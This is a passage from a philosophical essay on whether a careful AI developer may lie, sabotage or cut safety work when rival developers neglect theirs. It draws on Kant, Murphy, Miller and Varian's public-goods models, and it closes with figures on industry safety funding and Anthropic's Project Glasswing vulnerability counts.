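If B and C skip their safety cases openly, A has less justification for lying to them. Korsgaard says that her argument from the universal law formula does not cover a murderer who announces his intentions. She thinks you should refuse to answer him, though you may lie if he tries to force you to answer. By analogy, A could refuse to tell an open defector about its plans but would need a further reason to deceive it.

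Her theory has met several objections. In *Kantian Maxims and Lying*, the philosopher Alexander Pruss argues that the universal law formula itself commits Kant to forbidding lies. If so, both formulas forbid lying to the murderer, and the lower level of her theory cannot permit it.

The permission may also be too broad. Korsgaard imagines a philanthropist who pretends to be conducting a survey to find suitable people to give money to. You realize this and could get some of the money by lying. Her argument does not rule out this lie, because he too has deceived you. She replies that you lack the reasons you had for lying to the murderer, which were to save a life and to avoid serving his purposes, and that it would be better to tell the philanthropist you know what he is doing.

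Kugelberg and Stemplowska question whether advice about bad conditions must come from a theory of how everyone would behave in good ones. Korsgaard prefers civil disobedience to violence partly because it expresses the democratic principles of the society the protesters are trying to create. But people can value democracy without working out what a perfectly just society would be like. Similarly, A can care about public safety without knowing what the ideal AI industry would do.

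*Lying, Deception and Kant* describes the humanity formula in this theory as applying except when someone is defending themselves or another person against evil. On that reading, A may treat B differently but must still follow the formula toward everyone else. This fits her argument better than suspending the formula altogether because of B and C's wrongdoing, since the public has not tried to exploit A's honesty. Full suspension would also leave only the universal law formula to protect the public, and "skip it when rivals do, to avoid falling behind" passes that formula's practical test.

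Those people usually do not know about a training run and have no power to stop it, so by her standard they cannot consent to its risks. The wrong is clearest if A hides that it has skipped its safety case. It is less clear if A announces this and a government that could stop the run lets it proceed, because the public then has some knowledge and, through its government, some power.

### When a good act becomes something else

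In *Kantian rigorism and mitigating circumstances* (2006), the philosopher Tamar Schapiro makes room for exceptions in another way. She keeps Kant's view that acts are right or wrong in themselves, but argues that nonideal circumstances can corrupt an act. Other people's conduct can change what a good act amounts to, so that someone who performs it may only be going through the motions.

In a 2003 work, she distinguished breaking the rules of a practice from subverting the practice itself. A footballer who commits a foul breaks a rule, but the match goes on, and the other players still have a reason to follow the rules. But if the other team has taken a bribe to lose and is only pretending to play, outscoring them is no longer really winning. On this account, the murderer has subverted the practice of honest conversation, so answering him truthfully is no longer an ordinary act of honesty.

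One objection is that the murderer is still part of the practice and is exploiting it, because his question is useful to him only if people usually answer honestly. If that is a transgression rather than a subversion, the rule against lying still binds you. The account also needs a way to tell how much misconduct corrupts a practice. Without one, a developer could describe any broken rule as the collapse of the system.

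This approach can explain why some terms of the developers' imagined agreement change for A when others defect. If B uses A's safety research only to train a dangerous system sooner, A helps a reckless project by sharing it, and may give B and C an advantage by waiting two extra months.

A safety case does not change in the same way. Whatever B and C do, it is still an attempt to find out whether A's system could kill people. The question would be harder if safety cases became a sham across the industry, with developers publishing unchecked documents to reassure the public. A might then lend credibility to the deception by publishing its own. That would be a reason to criticise the practice or have A's work checked independently, but not a reason to stop testing.

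### Acting against a defector

Kantians who permit deception in self-defence can defend only limited deception by A. If A misled B about its timetable in a private conversation, it would deceive only a company that had tried to deceive it. If it published a false timetable, it would also deceive regulators, investors and the public, who had done nothing to lose their claim to the truth.

Sabotage is harder to justify. Korsgaard thinks her arguments about lying also apply to using force against wrongdoers, but she adds that force can injure them, which may be a separate wrong. Secretly corrupting B's training data could also make B's system more dangerous to everyone. And where there is a state, Kant leaves the enforcement of rights to public officials, not to whoever feels threatened. A might still be entitled to stop an immediate threat to life if the authorities could not act in time.

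Korsgaard recalls that Samuel Johnson said he would lie to the murderer, while Cardinal Newman thought it better "to knock the man down, and to call out for the police". For A, calling the police would mean taking its evidence to a regulator or a court, and warning the public if neither acted.

Lying to B and sabotaging B are at least directed at the company that broke the rules. When A skips its own safety case, it takes nothing from B that it is entitled to take, and the added danger falls mostly on other people, so A cannot call this self-defence against B. Even if A says it has to win to stop B from causing a disaster, its method still endangers people who have not threatened anyone.

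Kant discusses a case like this in the *Doctrine of Right*. After a shipwreck, a man pushes another off a plank to save his own life. Kant thinks threatening him with punishment would be useless, because he fears drowning now more than a death sentence later. But the push was still wrong, since the other man had done nothing to him. Necessity gives him at most an excuse. If A would lose only its lead, it has less of an excuse than he does.

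A defender of A could object that Kant's view would also forbid driving, because drivers endanger strangers who have not agreed to the risk. Kantians can reply with Fletcher's point that drivers impose similar risks on one another, and add that drivers do so under rules that require reasonable care. Nobody can deduce from the categorical imperative exactly how much testing a frontier system needs, but as in the tugboat case, B and C cannot lower the standard by ignoring it.

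Kantian ethics is less definite about how far A must go to reduce the danger that B and C create. Helping people is an imperfect duty, so A has to take people's safety seriously as an end, but Kant gives no formula for how much time or money A must spend protecting them from another developer's system.

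## When others do too little, is a fair share enough?

Kant gave only a rough measure of the duty to help. Philosophers who want a more exact one have mostly discussed world poverty, where most rich people give little and the few who do give could always save one more life. The same problem arises for safety work that A, B and C owe the public together.

### Murphy's limit on sacrifice

Some consequentialists hold that people must keep helping others until further help would burden them as much as it would benefit anyone else. Critics usually call this principle too demanding. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, Liam Murphy (2000) thinks its real fault is that it treats those who obey it unfairly. If everyone obeyed, each person would have to do little. The few who do obey have to do so much only because they must make up for everyone else.

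He therefore proposes the compliance condition, which DiGiovanni (2012) quotes in *Against Collective Consequentialism*. Under this condition, a moral principle must not demand more of people as they expect fewer others to comply. When some people defect, its demands on anyone else "should not exceed what they would be" if everyone complied from now on and nothing else about that person's situation changed. The condition covers only agent-neutral principles, which give everyone the same aim, such as making people in general better off.

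Murphy limits how much people must sacrifice rather than how many tasks they must do. Allen Speight's review of *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* quotes Murphy's short version, which says that people must do as much good as they can, but need not end up worse off than they would be under full compliance. To apply it, you work out how well off you would be if everyone complied from now on. You then find the action that does the most good in the actual world without leaving you worse off than that.

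A fair share can still be enormous. In one of Murphy's examples, his principle requires you to expose yourself to a lethal dose of radiation to prevent a nuclear explosion that would otherwise kill you and everyone else.

### Cohen and Miller

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen defended fair shares in his 1981 article "Who is starving whom?". According to DiGiovanni, Cohen divided up duties, whereas Murphy divides up sacrifices, and Cohen defended fairness by its results. Cohen thought that if a society's moral code told people to make up for defectors, many would conclude that the world would be no worse off if they gave nothing. He also thought that when some people give their share to the poor and others give nothing, only those who give nothing are responsible for the deaths that follow.

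David Miller (2013), in *Taking up the slack?*, considers parties that could prevent a harm together and know each one's fair share, such as countries with agreed fishing quotas. In his view, a country that keeps to its quota has done everything justice requires, and the countries that broke theirs remain responsible for what is left undone. Kugelberg and Stemplowska explain that part of his reasoning is that defectors are moral agents, unlike a tree that falls across the path to a pond, and that it is wrong to shift the burden of their failures to someone else.

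Miller still accepts that people may have a humanitarian obligation to do more than their share, but he denies that anyone may force them to. He makes an exception for a team that has committed to completing a task together. If A, B and C had jointly promised the public a certain amount of safety work, A might owe what the others left undone even as a matter of justice.

### Ninety units of safety work

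Suppose the public needs 90 units of safety work, each unit costs $10 million, and A, B and C are equally able to pay. Each developer's fair share is then 30 units, or $300 million. The table compares three views of what A owes. One requires only A's fair share, one also requires A to do all the work that B and C leave undone, and one requires the same but caps A's costs at $500 million.

| View | A's units if B and C do none | Left undone | A's units if only C does none | Left undone |
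|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair share | 30 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Full slack-taking | 90 | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Slack-taking with a cap | 50 | 40 | 45 | 0 |

When only C defaults, A and B divide its 30 units between them, so neither reaches the cap. But B may refuse to do its extra 15. On the full slack-taking view, B is then a defector too, and A owes 60 units. With the cap, A stops at 50 and leaves 10 undone. On the fair-share view, B did nothing wrong by refusing the extra units.

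The figure of 90 is a maximum, because an act consequentialist would let A stop once the burden of the next unit outweighed its benefit. The figure of 30 could also change, because Murphy's limit applies to A's sacrifice rather than the number of units. If A's testing laboratory could do another 10 units with no further sacrifice, A would owe 40.

A could also owe fewer than 30 units. Suppose B and C's defection costs A $200 million in lost sales whatever A does. Under full compliance, A would have lost only the $300 million it spent on safety work, so it can now spend $100 million, or 10 units, before it is worse off than it would have been. Taken literally, the limit would excuse A from 20 of its 30 units, although it is meant to protect A from doing its rivals' work. Speight raises a similar worry about poverty, where the principle seems to require little of many people, and notes that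 Murphy's answer is more complicated.

Doing exactly one's share can also be useless or even harmful. A commenter on the blog post *Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* (2008) imagines that you and I are each supposed to give a patient one dose of a medicine. One dose would only make him sick, while two would also prevent a much more serious disease. The commenter argues that if you fail to provide your dose, I should provide both or neither. The post's author replies that the fair-share view fixes the size of a person's sacrifice but not its form. So if 30 units were useless without the other 60, A could spend its $300 million on something that worked.

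### The second child

Most objections to fair shares rely on variations on Singer's pond. In one, two adults come across two drowning children, and one adult walks away. Horton reports in *Fairness and Fair Shares* (2011) that Murphy accepts the uncomfortable conclusion that the other adult may save one child and leave the second. Kugelberg and Stemplowska read Murphy as allowing that his principle may not cover some special emergencies, though it would still cover repeated ones.

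DiGiovanni points out that Murphy can sometimes avoid this result. If the rescuer has already ruined her shoes by wading in, saving the second child may require no further sacrifice, in which case she must save both. But suppose she is holding the first child in one arm and can reach the second only by soaking the expensive watch on her other wrist. She would not have had to soak the watch if the other adult had helped, so the compliance condition allows her to keep it dry and let the second child drown.

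The philosopher Richard Arneson gives a larger example, which Noggle (2009) retells in *Give Till It Hurts?*. A hundred people are drowning, and a hundred bystanders each have a life preserver. Ninety-nine of them don't bother to throw theirs. Mel throws hers, and on Murphy's view she is not obliged to do more, although she could easily throw the other ninety-nine.

Singer replies to the complaint of unfairness that giving more than one's share still prevents more suffering, even though it is regrettable that others give nothing. He thinks it does not matter whether the other adults walked away or a fallen tree kept them from the water. Similarly, the people at risk need the missing 60 units just as much whether B and C refused to contribute or went bankrupt.

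In *Coercing Compliers to Do More Than One's Fair Share*, Zofia Stemplowska (2019) defends a narrower duty. She writes about refugees, 85% of whom then lived in developing regions while many richer states tried to keep them out. She argues that meeting dire need comes before dividing the burden fairly. A state may refuse to help only if the burden on it would be unreasonable, and an otherwise reasonable burden does not become unreasonable because other states are shirking. Unlike Miller, she thinks others may enforce this duty.

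Stemplowska also finds it arbitrary to fix everyone's share at one moment. Adults may arrive at the pond a few seconds apart, and it is unclear when to count them. Similarly, if a fourth developer enters the industry just after C has defaulted, it is unclear whether A's fair share stays at 30 units or falls to 22.5. She adds that people already have duties to help when the need results from wrongdoing, since they ought to help children orphaned by murder as well as those orphaned by disease.

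Her final argument comes from the philosopher Victor Tadros. Suppose one of ten adults saves all ten children without effort. If each adult's share were fixed at one child, the other nine would still have a duty to save a child, even though no child is left in the water. A person's duty must therefore depend on what remains to be done.

Murphy's condition can withstand that argument, because the condition only sets a maximum, and demands may fall below it when others do more. The question about timing is harder for him, though it matters less when everyone knows how many developers there are. The political theorist Naima Chahboun also defends him in *The limits of nonideal duties* (2024), arguing that three common objections to fair shares fail against his version. But neither reply makes it easier to accept that someone may let a child drown to save a watch.

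### Who treats A unfairly?

Murphy does not think a principle of taking up slack is unfair in the standard sense, because everyone gets the same instructions under it. Horton answers with the case of Jake, a prisoner who agrees to a month of extra work in return for extra rations. When the month ends, the warden demands another and defends himself by saying that he treats every prisoner this way, but he is still treating Jake unfairly. Horton concludes that it is also unfair to make one person do another's work, because everyone who ought to contribute should share the burden, including those who refuse.

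Horton thinks this unfairness matters less when the extra sacrifice is small. It is a weak reason not to save the second child, but it could justify stopping when the sacrifice is very large. He gives no figures, but invented ones show how this might work. Suppose each unit of safety work is worth $40 million to the public and costs A $10 million. Suppose also that unfairness adds $1 million to the effective cost of the first unit beyond A's share, $2 million to the second, and so on. The thirtieth extra unit then has an effective cost of $40 million, equal to its value, so A should stop there, at 60 units in total. If only C defaults, A has 15 extra units to do. The last has an effective cost of $25 million, so A should do them all.

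The public can complain of unfairness too. *Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* argues that if helpers should not have to suffer for other people's moral failings, neither should the people who need help, who would suffer much more. Stopping at 30 units saves company A $600 million but leaves everyone else in more danger.

The philosopher Anja Karnein goes further and denies that the unfairness reduces A's duty at all. She separates what A owes the people at risk from what A, B and C owe each other. A can therefore owe the extra work even though it is unfair and B and C remain responsible for it. Aaron Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, is inclined to agree, and suggests that the unfairness should affect how much compensation defectors owe. If A does all 90 units, it might then have a claim of $300 million against each of its rivals.

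Finley calls what B and C have done burden dumping. They wrong the people they fail to protect, and they also wrong A by leaving it work they should have done. In his view, the unfairness comes from their conduct, not from the principle that requires A to step in. This answers Miller's worry that slack-taking excuses defectors, because B and C still have a duty to do their part while A covers for them. Finley leaves open how much slack A must take up.

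He considers a clever defence that each defector might offer. In his example, six children are drowning and three swimmers can save up to three each. One swimmer saves three while Smith and Jones do nothing. Jones can say that even if she had saved three, the first swimmer would still have had to save the other three, so she added nothing to his burden. Smith can say the same. B and C could use this defence too if A could manage no more than 45 units. If B had joined in, A and B would each have had to do 45, so B could claim that it had added nothing to A's burden.

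Finley replies with a case in which a poisoned man will die unless he gets both halves of an antidote, and Jones and Smith have one half each. If Jones offers hers and Smith refuses, only Smith is responsible for the death. If both refuse, both are responsible, even though neither could have saved the man alone. Smith and Jones are also both to blame at the pond, because each ignored a good reason to help and together they made the first swimmer's task harder. On this account, B cannot answer A's complaint by pointing out that C would have defected anyway.

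### How much could A owe?

Taking up all the slack becomes more demanding as the number of developers grows. Ten equal developers would each owe 9 of the 90 units, but if nine defected, the tenth would owe all 90, ten times its fair share. Stemplowska's limit on reasonable costs and Hooker's limit on a person's total sacrifice would each rule out some of these demands.

Garrett Cullity, as Noggle summarises him, defends a cap with a different argument. We ought to help other people keep their friendships and personal projects when we easily can. We could have no such duty if it were wrong for them to have these things. So it cannot be wrong for us to have them either, and morality cannot demand that we give them all up for strangers. A company has no friendships to protect, and the nearest equivalent may be the money it needs to stay in business. A cap that protected only that money would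 leave a rich developer owing a great deal.

Noggle objects to every cap, including Murphy's. Suppose Alice has already given as much as a cap requires, and then passes a child drowning in a shallow pond. Under the cap, she may walk on to keep her clothes clean. Similarly, suppose A has already spent its $500 million, and then notices a flaw in B's system that could kill thousands of people. It would be absurd for A to say that it had met its quota and did not need to make a phone call to report the flaw.

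Noggle proposes instead that people treat the welfare of others as one of the main projects of their lives. He compares this to Jane's restoration of her old bungalow. She need not work on it at every opportunity, but if she has time and money and never works on it, the restoration is not really her project. This view deals well with Alice, who is never finished helping. But it gives no figure for A, and a developer could easily persuade itself that publishing a little research was enough.

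Chahboun sees the limit set by fair shares as an advantage, since defences of slack-taking tend to omit one. She also argues that fair shares can ground duties to others as extensive as those of slack-taking, or more so. This could happen, for example, if the work is expensive for everyone. If each unit cost $100 million, A's fair share would be $3 billion. Murphy's condition would allow a principle to require all of it, while a duty that stopped at a reasonable cost might require less.

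### Would slack-taking encourage defection?

Cohen thought that a duty to take up slack would tempt people to leave the work to "those with tenderer consciences". Chahboun, in *Perverse Incentives in Justice Theory*, describes the situation as a game of Chicken, named after two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. These invented payoffs show the game with A and a single rival, with A's number first:

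| | Rival does its share | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A does whatever work is needed** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by defecting if its rival defects. Here A does better by doing the rival's share as well, because the worst outcome for both is that nobody does the work. The rival can exploit this by making its own defection irreversible before A decides, for example by disbanding its safety team or promising investors an early launch. A could do the same, and if both did so at once, nobody would do the work.

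Chahboun argues that a duty to take up slack encourages hasty decisions based on poor information. If too many people defect, the others may be unable to make up the difference, leaving more work undone than if nobody had accepted the duty. She also thinks these incentives threaten the reciprocity that duties of justice depend on, so she doubts that it is permissible to enforce a duty to take up slack.

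Defenders of slack-taking have only partial replies. Finley observes that B still does wrong if it relies on A, because B still owes its share. But he concedes that he has no answer if Cohen's point is purely psychological. DiGiovanni cites evidence from Singer that people give more when they see others giving generously. Even if that is true of donors, it may be false of companies, which compete with one another and gain customers while a rival is busy with safety work.

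Climate policy resembles the developers' situation more closely. Schwenkenbecher (2013), in *Bridging The Emissions Gap*, notes that several governments had promised deeper emissions cuts if others made them too. Australia, for instance, offered a cut of 5% by itself and 25% under an ambitious global deal. A country that does more than its share can help trigger these promises. She grants that refusing to contribute is sometimes right, if it is clearly a punishment and teaches others that defecting won't benefit them. But she thinks refusing is wrong when something of great moral importance is at stake and the refusal is likely only to prolong everyone's inaction.

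A cap also reduces the temptation to defect, at least for a rival that wants the work done. Suppose C has defaulted and B is considering it. If A will do whatever is needed, all 90 units get done even if B defaults, but if A stops at 50, B's default leaves 40 undone. A rival that does not care about the work needs a different incentive, such as a fine of at least the $300 million it saves by defecting.

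### Is holding back a way of helping?

All of these arguments treat safety work as a form of aid, but A is only partly like a bystander at a pond, because it is also training a dangerous system of its own. Murphy's condition covers only agent-neutral principles, which give everyone the same aims. The duty not to endanger people gives A and B different aims, because each must make sure its own system is safe. The condition therefore does not limit what A must spend to avoid endangering people.

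Murphy himself points out that duties not to harm can become extremely burdensome when other people behave badly. If a murderous regime orders you to help it kill, your only permissible options may be to flee or to accept your own death, even though the regime is to blame. B and C's recklessness can likewise make A's safety case much more burdensome without releasing A from completing it.

Applying Murphy's limit to the duty not to harm people, as well as the duty to help them, would let A cut its own safety testing once its rivals' defection had cost it enough in sales. That counts against extending the limit, though a strict consequentialist might still do so because they may see no deep difference between harming people and failing to help them. Murphy can accept a separate rule against causing harm because, according to Speight, he admits that his principle cannot serve as a basis for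 ethics by itself.

Writers on climate change have noticed the same gap in the debate. In *Climate Justice*, Hohl argues that cutting one's emissions is better understood as avoiding harm than as charity, which casts doubt on the usual objections that taking up others' slack is unfair and too demanding. In *Stepping in for the Polluters?*, Hohl and Roser (2011) accept that it is unfair for willing countries to compensate for the others, but argue that these countries still have a reason to do it because dangerous climate change violates human rights.

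If restraint is partly a duty not to harm, the 90 units no longer form a single pool. Suppose each developer's 30 units consist of 20 for testing its own system and 10 for research that protects everyone. A owes the 20 units of testing whatever its rivals do. The dispute about slack concerns only the 30 units of common research, of which A owes 10 on the fair-share view and 30 on the full slack-taking view. A therefore owes 30 or 50 units in total, compared with 30 or 90 before. The remaining 40 units are tests of B's and C's systems, which A may be unable to carry out.

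The complaint that the duty is too demanding is also weaker for A. The adult at the pond did not choose to be there and cannot escape the burden without letting a child die, whereas A can avoid the burden of testing its system by not training it. A might reply that the public needs a careful developer in the race, but that argument concerns the results of training and does not show that testing is too demanding.

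A may also be partly responsible for its rivals' behaviour. Stemplowska sets aside parties that helped to create a problem, because they owe repair as well as aid. If A's progress pushed B and C to hurry, A may owe some of the missing work as repair, and a limit on its duty to aid would not excuse it from that work.

Other people's wrongdoing can also make a duty not to harm more restrictive. In Stemplowska's example, you may normally pass a glass of water to a thirsty person, but not after you have seen someone put poison in it. Suppose A has built a tool for designing proteins that is safe by itself, and B then releases an unguarded system that can use the tool to design a toxin. A must now secure or withhold the tool, although it could have released the tool freely the day before. This requirement comes from A's own duty not to harm, not from a duty to do B's share.

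What A owes is harder to determine when the limit applies to a combined risk. Suppose a society accepts a total risk of catastrophe from AI of 0.3% a year, or 0.1% from each of three developers, and C's system brings a risk of 0.2%. To keep to the total, A and B would each have to reduce their risk to 0.05%. A's own 0.1% may do no more harm than before, but people accepted it as part of a total, and A cannot assume that they would accept it on top of C's 0.2%. If B's risk also rises to 0.2%, the total is above the limit even if A stops altogether, but any risk A adds still falls on people who already bear more than they agreed to.

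## Must a careful developer supply the safety work its rivals neglect?

In the example of the 90 units, A could do its rivals' share of the common research because a unit counted the same whoever did it. In much real safety work, it matters who does the work. Whether A can make up for what B and C neglect depends on how the developers' contributions combine.

### Three kinds of public good

A public good benefits people whether or not they helped to provide it, as clean air does. Economists used to assume that the amount available was the sum of everyone's contributions. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Jack Hirshleifer (1983) also described best-shot goods, where only the largest contribution counts, and weakest-link goods, where only the smallest does.

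Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses a city's defences to distinguish three kinds of good. If the strength of a single wall depends on its builders' total work, safety is a summation good. If the wall varies in height and attackers can climb over the lowest part, safety is a weakest-link good. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, safety is a best-shot good.

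The table applies the three rules to A, B and C.

| Kind of good | Each does 30 units | A does 30, B and C none | A does 90, B and C none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation (the total counts) | 90 | 30 | 90 |
| Best-shot (the largest counts) | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| Weakest-link (the smallest counts) | 30 | 0 | 0 |

If B and C do nothing, A can still bring a summation good back up to 90 units by doing all the work itself. A best-shot good does not fall as long as A contributes as much as the largest contributor would have. But a weakest-link good stays at zero no matter how much A does.

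With a best-shot good, defection affects who pays for the work more than whether it gets done. Suppose a reliable method for detecting deception in AI systems would cost $300 million to develop. It would be wasteful for all three developers to produce one, so a fair arrangement might have A do the work while B and C each pay it $100 million. If B and C refuse and A develops the method anyway, the public still gets it, but A pays $300 million instead of $100 million.

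### Which safety work can A replace?

A published alignment method (a technique for making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) is close to a best-shot good, because every developer can adopt the best one. It is not purely best-shot, because nobody knows in advance which line of research will succeed. If three developers each try a different approach with a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If only A tries, the chance is 30%. A could restore the 66% chance by paying for three approaches itself, though its teams might all overlook the same problem.

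The benefits of patching software accumulate, because each patch removes one way into a system. The benefits of collecting data that helps make models safer accumulate too. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out that developers have an incentive to leave collecting such data to others while they themselves win customers, and argues for making the data public.

Incident reports are also cumulative, but A can't fully make up for the ones B doesn't publish. A can report more of its own accidents and near misses, but it may never learn what has gone wrong inside B.

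The safeguards on each developer's own model are closest to a weakest-link good, most clearly in cases of deliberate misuse. Someone who wants help making a toxin will look for the model with the weakest safeguards. If B's model is just as capable and answers freely, better safeguards on A's model will not stop that person. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes a similar danger to the industry, since a disaster caused by one careless developer could turn the public against all of them.

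A developer's safety work can still reduce the total risk of disaster when its rivals neglect theirs, although Varian's model of a weakest-link good might seem to support matching their lower level of care. In that model, a self-interested party never does more than the least careful one, because any further effort is wasted. Accidents do not follow that rule exactly. Suppose developers A, B and C each have one system, which has a 1% chance of causing a disaster with a safety case and a 10% chance without one, and the risks are independent. If all three developers are careful, the total risk is about 3%. If B and C skip their safety cases, it is about 20%, and if A skips its own as well, it is 27%. A's safety case therefore still removes about seven percentage points of risk, but even if A made its own system perfectly safe, the risk from B and C would keep the total at 19%.

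Extra developers make safety more reliable when it depends on total effort, but less reliable when it depends on the weakest link. Varian finds this pattern in systems whose parties have different costs, because as more parties join, at least one is likely to have low costs and at least one is likely to have high costs.

### What is left to do about the weakest link

A can make B more likely to build safeguards, even though A cannot build them for B. In Varian's model, the level of a weakest-link good depends on the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost, so A can help by reducing that party's costs. For example, B might install a free filter for dangerous requests even if it would never have paid $50 million to develop one.

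A can also go first, which helps here as it does in the assurance game. Varian shows that if one party moves first and the other can see its choice, both end up at the highest level that the less concerned party would accept, so A's example cannot move B beyond that level.

The law can require care from developers that neglect safety. Varian finds that strict liability, under which a party pays for failures whether or not it was careless, does not generally produce enough care for a weakest-link good, where safety depends on the least careful party. A party that expects full compensation from another has no reason to be careful itself. He shows that a negligence rule can work better, because each party can avoid paying by meeting a set standard of care. A developer that cannot make up for its rivals' neglect therefore has a particular reason to ask for a legal standard that binds everyone.

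Such a standard would be easier to enforce if outsiders could check what companies run. Embedded evaluators are one way to do this, and cryptography may offer another. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system that lets a company commit to a particular model and then prove that each response came from it. These proofs would not show that the model was safe, but Anthropic says they could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI.

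Finally, A can make B's failures less harmful. If A helps fix security flaws in the software that hospitals and power stations use, criminals who misuse B's model will have fewer flaws to exploit. A can do much of this without B's cooperation, although B's safeguards will remain as weak as before.

### Does doing more invite others to do less?

Writers on climate change have argued about a similar shortfall, the emissions gap, which is the difference between the cuts needed to limit global warming and the cuts countries have promised. Schwenkenbecher, like Hohl and Roser, defends making up for the countries that fall short.

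Greenhouse gases suit their argument well because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so one country's extra cut can replace another's. The climate debate is a good guide to what A owes in shared research and software repairs, but a poor guide to what it owes in safeguards on B's model.

Extra cuts can also prompt other countries to emit more, which economists call leakage. If some countries burn less oil, its price falls and others may burn more. If a cut of 100 million tonnes leads other countries to emit an extra 20 million, total emissions fall by only 80 million. Where companies trade permits under a fixed limit on total emissions, the whole reduction can disappear, because a permit that one company does not need lets another pollute. A regulator that allowed AI developers a fixed total amount of risk would create the same problem, since B could take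 on whatever risk A had avoided.

Varian's model predicts an extreme version of this for summation goods. Each party wants a certain total and contributes only what the others leave undone. If B would fund 30 units of research alone, it funds 20 when A funds 10 and none when A funds 30. A's first 30 units therefore add nothing to the total, but every unit after that increases it, because B has nothing left to withdraw.

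The worry about encouraging defection is therefore most serious before B decides. Varian finds that parties contribute no more in total when they act in turn than when they act at the same time, and sometimes less, because whoever goes first can do nothing and leave the other to contribute, as in the game of Chicken.

Experiments support the view that the temptation to free ride depends on the kind of good. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer had people contribute one after another. The results strongly confirmed their prediction that free riding would be least common with weakest-link goods and most common with best-shot goods. The danger is therefore greatest with a published alignment method, because B can wait for A to produce it. A might reduce the temptation by matching B's contributions dollar for dollar, so that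 the common fund would lose two dollars for each one B withheld.

### What developers have supplied

Developers have put some money into joint funds. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million for independent research. In 2025, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business joined the British government and others in backing the Alignment Project, which began with £15 million. These sums are small for the industry. OpenAI alone expected to spend about 5,000 times the value of the first fund on computing power in 2026.

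Developers have also shared tools and tests. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models and published the results. That autumn, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that uses AI to probe other models for misbehaviour. Testing a rival's model is the closest A can come to doing B's safety work. But a thorough test needs B's cooperation, and B can ignore the results.

The most detailed figures concern software security. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of its models and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software, which anyone may use and modify and volunteers often maintain. In May it reported that it had also used Mythos itself to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects.

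Anthropic (2026) publishes a count of what its own scans have found. On 2 November it stood as follows:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
| Repaired by maintainers | 629 |

The security company VulnCheck reached a lower figure using Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. It counted 217 flaws that Anthropic had marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the ledger had gained only 15 fixes since early September, while Anthropic's scans had produced nearly 12,000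 new findings.

The two counts of repairs had differed before. In September, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck found 421 repairs on Anthropic's summary page but only 202 in the ledger (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). Cornelißen (*Glasswing*, 2026) thinks some of VulnCheck's criticism is right and some misreads the figures. He notes that the public record omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. Even by Anthropic's count, maintainers had repaired only about 12% of the flaws reported to them.

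Human review limits how quickly possible software flaws can be confirmed. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) said in October that people had been able to review only about 6,000 of the 29,000 possible flaws the company had found. Anthropic began to offer open-source projects free scans, and sent thousands of unreviewed reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports. Of the first 34, he judged that 19 were not security flaws and confirmed six as minor. Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings are real covers only those that outside firms reviewed, so his results do not contradict it.

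Someone has to find a flaw, check it, repair it and get users to install the repair, and a shortage of effort at any stage holds back the others. Security is therefore partly a weakest-link good, even where individual repairs add up. A developer that finds many more flaws may only shift work to the volunteers who handle the later stages, and they have not defected. Finley uses "burden dumping" to describe what defectors do to those who cover for them, but a developer that is trying to help could also dump burdens on others. Maintainers who asked for unreviewed reports have less reason to complain, though they may not have known how many would be wrong.

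AI might eventually do more of the repairs. OpenAI announced a similar effort, Project Daybreak, in June. But in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked one OpenAI model and one Anthropic model to repair six serious flaws, and the models usually failed. They often blocked only some of the routes an attacker could use, and sometimes changed how the program behaved.

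A mathematical proof that a program is free of certain flaws leaves maintainers less to check. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, finding bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Tom Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover only 239 specified entry points, inputs smaller than 64 megabytes and a simplified model of the computer. They rule out crashes and memory errors under those conditions, but do not make the libraries secure against every attack.

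This work also benefits the companies that do it. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* and complained that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws. A repaired flaw protects people whatever the company's motive, but if publicity is part of that motive, companies may neglect duller work, such as helping volunteers check reports.

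### Who owes the missing work?

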